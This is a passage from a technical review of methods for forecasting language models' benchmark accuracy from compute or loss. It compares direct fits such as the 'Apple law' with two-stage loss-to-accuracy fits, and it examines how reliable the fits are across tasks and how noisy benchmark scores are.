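Fitting the ceiling lowered the average error from 2.0 to 1.5 points. A change in the fitting procedure accounts for some of this, since errors also changed on benchmarks where the ceiling stayed at 100%. But most of the improvement was on PIQA, HellaSwag, WebQS and LAMBADA, where the fitted ceiling was below 100%. On WebQS, the error fell from 1.7 to 0.3 points even though the fitted ceiling was implausible.

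A fitted ceiling can therefore improve a short forecast without being the benchmark's real limit. If the estimated HellaSwag ceiling refers to normalised accuracy, it equals about 93% ordinary accuracy. OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4 in 2023, although with a different evaluation setup. Using the fitted ceiling to forecast a much larger model's accuracy would have given too low a figure.

A few months before the Apple study, Schaeffer and colleagues got a more extreme result when they fitted the same formula, including the constant E, to the pass rates of Pythia models on GSM8K. For a single attempt, E was about 2, which implies a ceiling of 14%. GPT-4 scored 92% on this benchmark, though its training data included some of GSM8K's training questions. The 14% ceiling describes the pass rate the Pythia models seemed to be approaching, and has little to do with how many GSM8K problems are solvable.

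They also tested how far the formula could extrapolate by predicting the largest Pythia model's pass rate from progressively smaller models. Whether the model had one attempt or a hundred, the forecasts were reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Even then, the error in −log of the pass rate was around 10%. For a true pass rate of 5%, that would mean a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%.

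### Several attempts per problem

For coding benchmarks, Krajewski and colleagues extend the Apple law to pass@k:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C · log k

Here α is negative, because −log Q falls as compute rises. At any fixed compute, the formula is the power law in k from the section on averaging. The last term lets extra attempts help large models more than small ones. On HumanEval, the formula was fitted to models below 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs with up to 32 attempts. The mean error was 1.1 points on those data and 2.8 points on the rest.

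The appendix's derivation of this formula from a lower bound on pass@k has a sign error and relies on loose approximations, so the formula is better treated as an empirical description.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimated separate constants for each number of attempts, k. On GSM8K, the easier benchmark, E fell to almost zero by about a hundred attempts, which removed the apparent ceiling, and the exponent rose from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.38 with 10,000. On MATH, the harder benchmark, E was still about 0.45 with 10,000 attempts, which implies a ceiling of 64%.

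### Other data and averages over benchmarks

Krajewski and colleagues also trained models on C4, a collection of web text, to test whether the law depended on their training data. They used 44 compute budgets of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. These models performed at chance on code and mathematics, which C4 hardly covers. The Apple law again fit well on the eight benchmarks where accuracy rose more than ten points above chance. This supports the shape of the curve, but Krajewski and colleagues did not report forecasts for larger models trained on C4.

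They also fitted the law to the average score across ten benchmarks. The error on larger models was 1.2 points, lower than for most single benchmarks. The average left out LBPP, because only fairly large models made progress on it. It also left out GSM8K, which had the largest errors, so the 1.2-point figure may understate the error for a broader set of tasks.

### GPT-4 and the average of logarithms

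OpenAI had used a similar power law for its HumanEval forecast in 2023. If pᵢ is the pass rate on problem i, its formula is

−mean(log pᵢ) = A/C^α

OpenAI averages the logarithms of the pass rates on individual problems, whereas Krajewski and colleagues take the logarithm of the average pass rate. The results can be very different. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, and the negative logarithm of that average is 0.69. The average of the two negative logarithms is 1.20, which corresponds to a pass rate of 30%.

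OpenAI's order has a mathematical advantage when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose that −log pᵢ falls as a power law with the same exponent on every problem, and that some increase in compute halves it. Pass rates of 90% and 10% then become 95% and 32%. The mean of −log pᵢ also halves, from 1.20 to 0.60, so it follows a power law with the same exponent. But −log of the average pass rate falls by only about a third, from 0.69 to 0.46. So if individual problems follow the Apple law, the benchmark average generally won't unless the problems are equally difficult.

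However, a single problem with no recorded successes makes the mean infinite. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough attempts, which is one reason the forecast excluded the 15 hardest. It suspected that the relationship also held for those, but couldn't measure such low pass rates. The mean logarithm also doesn't determine the ordinary pass rate, which is what a user would want to know. It gives only a lower bound, which in the example was 30% when the true average was 50%.

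OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training finished, and its thousandfold extrapolation was a much harder test than a 6.7-fold one. However, the technical report plots the results for only one of the six difficulty groups, describes the others in words, and gives no error figures. The results are strong evidence that some measures of ability are predictable over a long range, but they can't be compared directly with the errors in the Apple study.

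### Why might the Apple law work?

Krajewski and colleagues don't explain why accuracy would follow the formula. They leave open whether it results from a benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions or from the way errors shrink as models improve.

The Apple law may fit a single question with a written answer because the total loss on the answer, ℓ, falls towards zero as a power law in compute. The answer's probability, exp(−ℓ), would then follow the law exactly. If part of the loss never disappears, the probability follows the version with a ceiling. This does not explain why the law fits multiple-choice benchmarks, or averages over questions of unequal difficulty.

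A mix of easy and hard questions could also produce the curve. If each question is answered correctly only above a sharp threshold of compute, the logarithms of the thresholds must follow a Gumbel distribution to give the Apple law. This distribution is a skewed bell curve with a long tail of hard questions. In the earlier example, compute must grow by 2.1 factors of ten to raise accuracy from 10% to 50%, and by another 3.3 to raise it from 50% to 90%. Under the logistic, each of these steps takes 2.2 factors of ten.

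A long tail of hard questions is plausible, but the study did not measure thresholds. The fitted exponents imply that the thresholds have a standard deviation of about 1.5 orders of magnitude on GSM8K and 4.3 on WebQS. Researchers could check these estimates against the answers to individual questions.

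## Is it better to predict a loss first and accuracy second?

The main alternative to a direct fit is a two-stage fit, which predicts a loss from the planned training run and then converts that loss to accuracy. A common version uses these two equations:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Q = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

The first is the loss scaling law. The second is a logistic curve in which L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, k sets the steepness, and a and b set the limits. Accuracy rises as loss falls, so either a or k is negative.

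Loss falls smoothly with compute even among models that still score at chance, so every model in the ladder helps to fit the first stage, which predicts loss. The second stage, which predicts accuracy from loss, can use any model for which both are known, including older models and checkpoints from partway through a training run.

Researchers use two kinds of loss. General validation loss is the average loss on ordinary text held back from training, such as a sample of C4, and it is the same for every benchmark. Answer loss is the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, given the questions, and is usually divided by the answers' length. Answer loss is closer to what the benchmark measures, but it is computed from far less text.

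### From general loss to accuracy

General loss is useful because models trained on the same data tend to get the same benchmark scores at the same loss, whatever their size. Du and colleagues saw this in their three main models and again in 28 smaller ones, which had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion training tokens. On each benchmark, scores from models of all sizes lay close to a single curve when plotted against loss. The correlation between loss and score was about −0.99 on TriviaQA and HellaSwag.

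The curve is less helpful on the four benchmarks where scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. All 28 smaller models scored close to chance on these. A first-stage fit could have predicted how much compute a larger model would need to reach a loss of 2.2, but the smaller models' scores didn't show that accuracy would start to rise there, or how quickly.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, avoided this problem by choosing benchmarks on which small models already did well. From 46 tasks they kept the 17 on which a model with 154 million parameters could score at least ten points above chance. They predicted the average error rate, Err = 1 − Q, over those 17 from the loss on C4:

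Err = ε − k·e^(−γL)

At high loss the error rate stays near ε, and it drops increasingly fast as the loss falls. The formula therefore describes only the lower part of an S-curve in accuracy and does not level off as accuracy approaches 100%.

Gadre and colleagues fitted its three constants to six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, then predicted the average error rate of a model with 6.9 billion. That model used more than 20 times the compute of the other six combined. The prediction's relative error was 0.05% for models trained on RedPajama, a public collection of text, and 0.14% and 2.9% for models trained on two other datasets.

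The 0.05% error was partly luck, since chance variation in test scores would normally cause a larger one. It also depended on a single 1.4-billion-parameter model in the second stage, without which the error rose to 10.6%. Forecasts for individual benchmarks were much worse. The predicted error rate on HellaSwag was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training data. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) later re-analysed all 46 tasks.

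Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) predicted scores on individual benchmarks in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*. They trained twelve models with up to 3 billion parameters, only three of which beat chance on most of the benchmarks. To get enough data for the second stage, they saved up to 30 checkpoints per training run and kept those that scored at least five points above chance. They fitted a straight line from loss to score because it predicted better than a sigmoid.

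Predicting loss first and accuracy second gave relative errors on six benchmarks within 5% for a model with 7 billion parameters and within 10% for one with 13 billion. These models used about 5 and 10 times the compute of the largest model used in the fit. A direct fit did much worse, but it used a plain rising power law, which cannot level off.

Chen and colleagues argue that fitting accuracy directly to compute is unreliable because models with the same compute can differ in accuracy, depending on their size, training tokens and learning-rate schedule. But their first stage predicts loss from compute alone, so it has the same weakness. The 13-billion-parameter model had about 97 training tokens per parameter, while the ladder models had about 180. This difference may have contributed to its larger error.

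General loss also becomes a poorer guide when the training data changes. If a developer adds code to the mixture, the loss on code may fall while the loss on other text rises, so the average may stay the same even though the model's abilities are quite different. Chen and colleagues instead predicted a separate loss for each kind of text and used a small neural network to convert the losses to a score. For most benchmarks, the errors on new mixtures of text and code were within 10%.

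### From answer loss to accuracy

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used answer loss to forecast the ARC-Challenge score of its largest Llama 3 model. Meta's researchers trained models with 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOPs and found the best model size at each level of compute. They fitted a straight line from compute to answer loss for these models, then a sigmoid from answer loss to accuracy. For the sigmoid, they also included the older Llama 2 models, which used more compute but had different training data and a different tokenizer.

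The target model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, 3,800 times the compute of the largest run in the first stage, and the forecast was only slightly too low. This is one of the longest published extrapolations, but it covers one model and one benchmark, and the paper gives no error figure. A model that large was probably also near the top of the curve on ARC-Challenge, where even a sizeable error in predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy very little.

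Bhagia and colleagues used answer loss with their low-cost ladder to forecast their two target models' scores on eight benchmarks. They fitted the second stage to about 1,400 checkpoints, after smoothing out some of the noise, and added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to keep the curve sensible. They also repeated the forecasts with general loss on C4 in place of answer loss. The table gives the absolute errors in percentage points, with averages calculated from the rows:

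| Benchmark | Answer loss, 7B model | Answer loss, 13B model | C4 loss, 7B model | C4 loss, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| SocialIQA | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
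| Average | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

With answer loss, the forecasts for the first four benchmarks were within about two points, but the average error on the other four was 6.9 points. C4 loss had the lower average error, entirely because it was much more accurate on the two ARC benchmarks. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend answer loss for general use. They give more weight to MMLU and HellaSwag, which have at least 10,000 questions each, and doubt that C4 loss would work for benchmarks on unusual subjects.

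They used the same ladder to forecast a model with 32 billion parameters and nearly 600 times the compute of the largest ladder model. The errors were generally larger, but they stayed within three points on HellaSwag, PIQA and SocialIQA.

Answer loss does not account for the wrong answers, so Bhagia and colleagues also tried the average of −log p_choices(correct), calculated from length-adjusted losses. Given the target models' actual values, this measure predicted accuracy with a mean relative error of 2.75%, compared with 3.6% for answer loss. But it was hard to predict precisely enough from model size and training tokens. On PIQA, accuracy rose from chance to 83% as the measure fell from 0.69 to 0.65. The complete two-stage forecasts had a mean error of about five points, and the errors on MMLU were 9.0 and 10.4 points.

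A good intermediate quantity has to be predictable from the training plan and closely related to accuracy. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) consider ordinary loss poorly aligned with benchmark abilities and propose substitutes built from token-level statistics such as entropy.

Bhagia and colleagues suggest checking in advance whether a benchmark is predictable by measuring how much its answer loss fluctuates over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, the size of these fluctuations had a correlation of 0.82 with the second-stage error for the 7-billion-parameter model. The correlation falls to about 0.33 without WinoGrande, which had both the largest fluctuations and by far the largest error, so the check may identify a very noisy benchmark but is a weak guide to the rest.

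All these results are for the cloze format. In the lettered format, accuracy on every benchmark jumped early in the training of the two target models, and no sigmoid could describe its relationship with answer loss. The two models also had different accuracies at the same answer loss, so Bhagia and colleagues had to fit each model separately, using its own checkpoints from after the jump. The MMLU forecasts were within 0.4 points, but they required about half of the smaller model's training run and a quarter of the larger one's.

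### Predicting one loss from another

A developer who changes the training data might have to train a new ladder. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, looked for a way to reuse an old one. They paired models that had used the same compute on different datasets, and found that the losses followed a shifted power law:

L_y = K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are the values they approach with unlimited training, and K and κ are fitted constants. The same kind of formula relates a model's training loss to its loss on benchmark answers, and the benchmark losses of two models to each other. It worked even when one dataset was all code and another contained none. In some settings, Brandfonbrener and colleagues predicted loss more accurately with this formula than by extrapolating a scaling law for the new dataset alone.

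These formulas predict losses, so a forecaster still has to convert them to accuracy. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) includes a model that never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, although its losses followed the shifted power law. The study tested many architectures, tokenizers and training settings, and concluded that the relationship between losses depends mainly on the training data. Forecasters therefore have reason to be cautious about using second-stage data from models trained on different data, as Meta did with Llama 2. The curve from answer loss to accuracy may be more stable than the relationship between losses, but a forecaster would need to check this.

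### Direct and two-stage fits compared

Bhagia and colleagues also tried a direct fit, merging their two equations into one formula with seven constants that predicts accuracy from parameters and training tokens. It did worse than the two-stage fit on four of the eight benchmarks. Its average error was more than 30 points, so the errors on those four must have averaged more than 50 points. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted accuracy did not change with model size.

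Errors that large suggest that the fitting procedure failed. It estimated seven constants from sixteen finished models, without the 1,400 checkpoints used in the second stage of the two-stage fit. The result is a good reason to avoid this formula on a small ladder, but weak evidence against simpler formulas such as the Apple law.

Krajewski and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They compared their two direct formulas with two-stage fits that used a straight line or a logistic curve for the second stage. All four were fitted to models with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs:

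| Method | Mean absolute error on larger models (points) | R² on the fitted models |
|---|---|---|
| Apple law | 1.5 | 0.986 |
| Broken law | 2.0 | 0.993 |
| Two stages, straight line | 4.4 | 0.943 |
| Two stages, logistic curve | 4.7 | 0.974 |

R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that a fit accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

The paper describes these errors as averages over all twelve of its benchmarks, but they match the averages for only five (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag). The reported standard deviations of the relative errors also match those five, for both direct formulas. Over all twelve, the mean error was higher, at 2.0 points for the Apple law and 2.5 for the broken law.

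The paper scores only these five benchmarks with length-corrected accuracy. The two-stage averages presumably cover the same five. If so, the comparison leaves out mathematics, code and every other benchmark with written answers, including GSM8K, where the Apple law had its largest error.

Krajewski and colleagues also varied how much compute they used for fitting. The two-stage fits generally needed larger models than the direct fits before their relative error reliably fell below 10%. This is evidence against the idea that predicting a loss first makes better use of small models, at least in their setup.

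Xu and colleagues also got a smaller mean error by fitting accuracy directly with their single exponential formula than by predicting training loss first.

### Do the errors compound?

Krajewski and colleagues blame compounding errors: a small mistake in the predicted loss becomes a larger mistake in accuracy. In symbols, if e₁ is the error in the predicted loss and e₂ is the error that the second stage would make even with the correct loss, then

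error in accuracy ≈ e₂ + s·e₁

where s is the slope of the curve from loss to accuracy. The slope is greatest in the middle of the sigmoid. Bhagia and colleagues' fitted curve for HellaSwag shows how much this matters. In the table, the predicted loss is always 2% too high:

| True answer loss (bits per byte) | Predicted loss | Accuracy at the true loss | Accuracy at the predicted loss | Error (points) |
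|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.020 | 29.7% | 28.9% | −0.8 |
| 0.77 | 0.785 | 62.5% | 58.9% | −3.6 |
| 0.55 | 0.561 | 94.8% | 94.2% | −0.6 |

The same relative error in loss causes an accuracy error of 3.6 points in the steep part of the curve and less than one point near either end. Compounding error is therefore a risk for benchmarks where the target model will score in the middle of the range.

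The errors from the two stages can also cancel. For Bhagia and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model on SocialIQA, the relative error was 4.3% for the predicted loss and 4.7% for the accuracy predicted from the actual loss, but only 2.0% for the complete forecast. On ARC-Challenge, the two stages had errors of 7.0% and 7.6%, and the complete forecast had an error of 16.9%.

Compounding also seems too small to explain the whole gap in the Apple study. On the HellaSwag curve, the predicted loss would have to be off by about 3% to 4% to produce an accuracy error of 4.7 points. Bhagia and colleagues missed the HellaSwag loss by only 0.3% and 1.2%, although they extrapolated much further. The curves in the Apple study may be steeper and its other benchmarks noisier, but Krajewski and colleagues report errors only for the complete forecasts, so we don't know how much the first stage contributed.

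A direct fit also has to cross the steep region. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a single formula for accuracy, which makes the same forecasts if the constants are the same. Any disadvantage of using two stages must therefore come from the choice of formulas or from how the constants are estimated. One possible cause is that the first-stage fit weights errors in loss equally everywhere, although they affect accuracy much more in the steep region. A direct fit minimises errors in accuracy or in a function of accuracy.

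The formulas themselves may be at fault. In the table, both two-stage fits had a lower average R² than the direct fits on the small models used for fitting, although Krajewski and colleagues write that two-stage fits often matched these models more closely. The two-stage forecasts therefore started from a poorer description of the data. A straight line from loss to accuracy would also tend to overshoot on SciQ and HellaSwag, where accuracy was already levelling off.

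In the Apple models, logistic curves relating various losses to accuracy mostly had an R² above 0.95, but a fit that close can still leave errors of several points. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points across the models, an R² of 0.95 leaves a typical error of 3.4 points. On MMLU, an R² of about 0.97 came with a typical error of 1.6 points. The typical error on HellaSwag was only about 0.2 points, but that is still the error in fitting existing models, not in forecasting new ones.

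### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| | Bhagia and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter in the fit | 20 to 200 | 20 |
| Tokens per parameter in the targets | About 570 and 380 | About 20 |
| Target compute, relative to the largest fitted model | About 80 and 200 times | Up to 6.7 times |
| Direct formula | Seven constants | Two constants (Apple law) or six (broken law) |
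| Second-stage data | About 1,400 checkpoints and one artificial point | Models with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs |
| Benchmarks compared | Eight | Apparently five |

The tokens-per-parameter ratio probably matters most. If every model has the same ratio and recipe, compute largely determines the loss, so the loss adds little information about accuracy and is another quantity to estimate. In that case, almost any measure that changes smoothly with compute will also be closely related to accuracy. That may be why Krajewski and colleagues found little difference between kinds of loss, while Bhagia and colleagues found that the choice between answer loss and C4 loss changed the ARC-Challenge error by about nine points.

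A varying ratio of tokens to parameters does not by itself require predicting loss first. Compute alone is not enough to predict accuracy in that case, but a direct formula can use parameters and tokens separately. Krajewski and colleagues fitted such a formula to models with four ratios. Its mean error was 1.8 points on the models left out of the fit, which included all those with a fifth, higher ratio.

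Krajewski and colleagues may also have treated low scores differently in the two methods. They left out models that scored less than five points above chance when fitting the Apple law, but describe no such filter for the two-stage fits. Including such low-scoring models would flatten a straight line fitted from loss to accuracy, which is why Chen and colleagues removed them.

For short extrapolations at a fixed ratio, the evidence favours a direct fit with few constants. For long extrapolations, the two-stage method has the better record on individual multiple-choice benchmarks, though partly because its users have attempted longer ones. Its clearest practical advantage is the extra data it gets from checkpoints. Researchers could test how much these data help by fitting the Apple law in parameters and tokens to Bhagia and colleagues' sixteen ladder models and comparing the two methods'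 forecasts for the same targets.

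## On how many benchmarks do the fits hold?

Most of the forecasts so far covered a dozen benchmarks or fewer, and forecasters often chose ones on which small models already beat chance. Gadre and colleagues, for instance, tested their models on 46 tasks but made forecasts for only 17. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho examined all 46 and found that accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39%.

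### What counts as a fit

For Lourie, Hu and Cho, a task is predictable if accuracy is roughly a linear function of the loss after some simple transformation. They used Gadre and colleagues' formula, which for accuracy becomes

Q = (1 − ε) + k·e^(−γL)

Here L is the loss on a fixed validation text. On a plot of accuracy against e^(−γL), the models should lie on a straight line. Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the tasks by eye, without a minimum R², because they thought researchers could disagree about a formal threshold just as easily. The other 28 tasks showed five different patterns:

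| Pattern | Accuracy as the loss falls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Falls | Hindsight Neglect |
| Non-monotonic | Switches between rising and falling | CommonsenseQA |
| Noisy | Rises, but with a lot of scatter | ARC-Challenge |
| Trendless | Stays flat, or scatters too much to show a trend | BoolQ |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, jumps, then levels off | Four-digit addition |

The examples come from several studies, and the same task can show a different pattern in other models.

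Hindsight Neglect comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, the contest behind *Inverse Scaling*. Each question describes a bet and asks whether taking it was a good decision, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy fell during training at every model size, though OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 reversed the trend. Some trends reversed within one training run. On Resisting Correction, which asks a model to repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes, the largest model's accuracy fell, rose and fell again.

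The 39% depends heavily on the definition of a fit, because a task whose curve is a sigmoid counts as a failure. An earlier version of the paper says that a sigmoid fits the breakthrough tasks better. A logistic curve or the Apple law might therefore fit more than 18 of the tasks, although no steadily rising curve can fit the inverse and non-monotonic ones.

The 39% figure is also based on how closely the curves fit existing models. Lourie, Hu and Cho did not hold out the larger models and try to predict their performance, so the curves for some of the 18 tasks could still give bad forecasts.

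Many of the failures may be tasks that were too hard for these models. Gadre and colleagues chose their 17 tasks because a small model already did well on them. That count is close to 18, and although the two lists need not contain the same tasks, a large overlap would not be surprising.

### Changing the validation text or the test

Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. On HellaSwag, both sets followed the same curve when the validation text was C4. When the validation text was code in 100 programming languages, the curves separated, and the models trained on C4 seemed much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models seemed better when the validation text was C4, and the C4 models seemed better when it was code.

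An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose two models both score 60% on a benchmark. Model A has a loss of 2.9 on web text and 2.5 on code. Model B saw more code in training and has a loss of 3.0 on web text and 1.5 on code. The model that reaches 60% at a higher loss seems to get more accuracy out of the same loss, and that is B if accuracy is plotted against web-text loss but A if it is plotted against code loss.

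The two models' positions on the horizontal axis have changed, but their accuracies haven't. This is a problem when comparing datasets by loss, or when fitting one curve from loss to accuracy across models with different training data. It doesn't affect a direct fit from compute, or a two-stage fit in which all the models share the same data.

Changes to the test can alter accuracy itself. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of 200 DataDecide checkpoints on the ten tasks that both studies used. Three of the tasks showed clearly different trends:

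- **CommonsenseQA** was non-monotonic in Gadre and colleagues' models but followed a clean curve in the DataDecide models. Gadre and colleagues used a version with fewer answer options.
- **BoolQ** had no visible trend in the DataDecide models. Gadre and colleagues' models covered a wider range of losses, and a trend appeared.
- **MMLU** improved in both studies, but the shape of the curve and the amount of scatter were very different.

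The two studies also differed in model architecture, prompts, the number of worked examples in each prompt, and whether the model chose a letter or compared whole answers. We therefore can't tell how much of the change in CommonsenseQA or MMLU came from the test format alone. The BoolQ result is simpler to explain and suggests that some "trendless" tasks would show a trend if a wider range of models were tested.

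Lourie, Hu and Cho left SocialIQA out of their analysis because the evaluation program that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their experiments contained wrong answer labels for it. Someone who saw only the resulting curve for SocialIQA could easily have concluded that the ability it tests scaled strangely.

### Why did the Apple law fit so well?

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the Apple law to all twelve of their benchmarks and predicted larger models' accuracy to within two points on average. This is hard to reconcile with the other study's 39% success rate, but the two studies differ in several ways.

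The studies used different benchmarks, which probably explains a good part of the gap. The Apple study leaves out MMLU, CommonsenseQA and BoolQ, the three tasks whose trends changed between setups. It includes ARC and HellaSwag, where Wu and Lo found that accuracy improved steadily in most of their difficulty groups, unlike on MMLU. Krajewski and colleagues also warn that mixed collections of tasks like BIG-Bench, which supplied some of the 46, can produce steps or reversals.

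The Apple models also shared one recipe. Different ratios of tokens to parameters do not seem to be a serious obstacle, since the version of the Apple law with separate terms for each also forecast well. Training data had a larger effect. For the models trained on C4, accuracy on four of the twelve benchmarks stayed within ten points of chance, and those four would probably count as trendless by Lourie, Hu and Cho's standards.

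A consistent recipe may also reduce scatter among small models, which are sensitive to hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate). Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted loss scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They couldn't recover the law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters at each scale. With 64 combinations, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

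The problem shrinks as models grow. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would find such a combination 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger one. In a poorly tuned ladder, the small models will miss their best loss by varying amounts. This could also make a benchmark look noisy, although Lourie and colleagues measured only loss here.

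Krajewski and colleagues also left out near-chance models, whose scores form the flat part of a breakthrough curve. Without them, the remaining points rise and level off much as the Apple law predicts. Filtering can therefore make the law fit a breakthrough task, but the fit then doesn't predict when the rise begins. Filtering cannot make the law fit a task on which accuracy falls.

The short extrapolation helps explain the small forecast errors. But it can't explain the difference in how well the curves fit, because Lourie, Hu and Cho didn't extrapolate.

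The shape of the formula probably matters more. The Apple law, unlike Gadre and colleagues' formula, can describe accuracy that levels off. A formula more flexible than the Apple law may not improve a forecast. Caballero and colleagues fitted their broken law to performance on four-digit addition as a function of training set size. Performance jumps at a size of about 415, and the law could predict performance beyond the fitted sizes only when the fit included sizes of 720 or more. Their noiseless simulation also showed that a sharp jump limits how early a forecast can start.

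Neither study separates these explanations. Both sets of results are public, so one could fit the Apple law to the 46 tasks, with and without the near-chance models, to see how much of the gap comes from the formula and how much from the filtering.

### How much noise is in a benchmark score?

Suppose a model answers a randomly chosen question correctly with probability p. Its score on the question is 1 or 0, with a variance of p(1 − p). The average over n independent questions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so its standard error is

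SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that solves half of HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.25/164) = 0.039, or about 4 percentage points. At the same accuracy on MMLU's 14,042 questions, it is 0.4 points. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

This formula treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool. In a model ladder, every model answers the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises all the scores and may leave the trend much the same. The noise around the trend is therefore smaller than the formula implies. Suppose a model solves half of HumanEval's problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Each problem has a variance of 0.09 instead of 0.25, so the standard error is 2.3 points with one attempt per problem and 0.7 points with ten.

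Training also adds noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge and found that accuracy varied within a range of 1.7 points. If the fluctuations are independent and roughly normal, that range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

Separate training runs can differ by more. DataDecide's 1,050 models include three random seeds for every dataset and model size. Magnusson and colleagues trained all three seeds to completion only at 1 billion parameters, where the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points for some datasets on most tasks. A forecast for one such model could easily miss by 2 points even if the curve were exactly right.

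Few developers can afford to repeat a large training run to measure this variation. Heineman and colleagues tested whether the variation between the last checkpoints of one run could serve as a cheaper measure, by training 20 more models with different seeds or data orders. The benchmarks that varied most between runs were generally those that varied most between checkpoints, with an R² of 0.82 for seeds and 0.86 for data order. Developers can therefore use late checkpoints to identify noisy benchmarks, even if these checkpoints understate how much a new run would differ.

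### Signal and noise

Noise matters less if models' true scores are far apart. Heineman and colleagues use a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models with similar compute, divided by the group's mean score. The noise is the standard deviation of the scores at a run's last checkpoints, divided by their mean.

They tested whether the signal-to-noise ratio indicates when small models are reliable for choosing between datasets. For each pair of DataDecide datasets, they checked whether the small models and the 1-billion-parameter models ranked the two datasets in the same order. Across benchmarks, the share of pairs ranked in the same order had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratio. Signal alone and noise alone predicted this share poorly. HellaSwag, for example, has little noise, but models' scores on it are also close together.

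They also used two-stage fits to forecast the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. The table shows some of the results, first for each benchmark's usual score and then for the loss on the correct answers, in bits per byte. The forecast errors are relative, and the signal-to-noise ratios are for models with 1 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Forecast error, usual score | Signal-to-noise, answer loss | Forecast error, answer loss |
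|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 2.5% | 61.8 | 0.5% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 1.4% | 14.9 | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 4.3% | 35.9 | 0.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 9.7% | 44.8 | 2.1% |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 0.4% | 48.0 | 1.9% |
| MBPP (Python problems) | 2.0 | 23.6% | 41.8 | 1.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 38.6% | 7.0 | 5.9% |

If 25 models differed only by chance, the gap between the best and worst would average about four standard deviations. Ratios of 1.2 and 2.0 therefore suggest that GSM8K and MBPP scores are almost useless for telling which of these small models is better. Answer loss separates the models much more clearly, but the low errors in the last column leave out any error from converting answer loss to accuracy.

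The forecast for SocialIQA was accurate despite a low ratio. Heineman and colleagues argue that a forecast error smaller than the target model's fluctuations can only be luck, so a single good forecast on a noisy benchmark is weak evidence for a method.

Across 30 tasks, the noise in the target model's scores correlated at 0.65 with the forecast error, which corresponds to about 43% of the variation in error. Some of that correlation may arise because both quantities are measured relative to the score, so a low score makes both larger.

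Averaging several checkpoints removes some of the noise. When Heineman and colleagues did this for the models used in the fit, the forecast error fell on 20 of the 30 tasks. The error in forecasting answer loss on GSM8K fell from 7.5% to 3.9%.

Leaving out noisy questions can also help. Dataset rankings were 2.6 points more reliable when based on the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios than when based on all 57. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may also be a sign of poor questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with many label errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about seven would be expected by chance.

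Noise may also limit how much a fitted curve improves on simply comparing small models. Magnusson and colleagues found that ranking the datasets by the scores of 150-million-parameter models correctly ordered about 80% of pairs at 1 billion parameters. None of eight scaling-law methods did better for the same compute. Unlike a ranking at one size, a fitted curve can in principle show that one dataset will overtake another, but errors in the fitted curves may have cancelled out this advantage.

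### Forecasting without a formula

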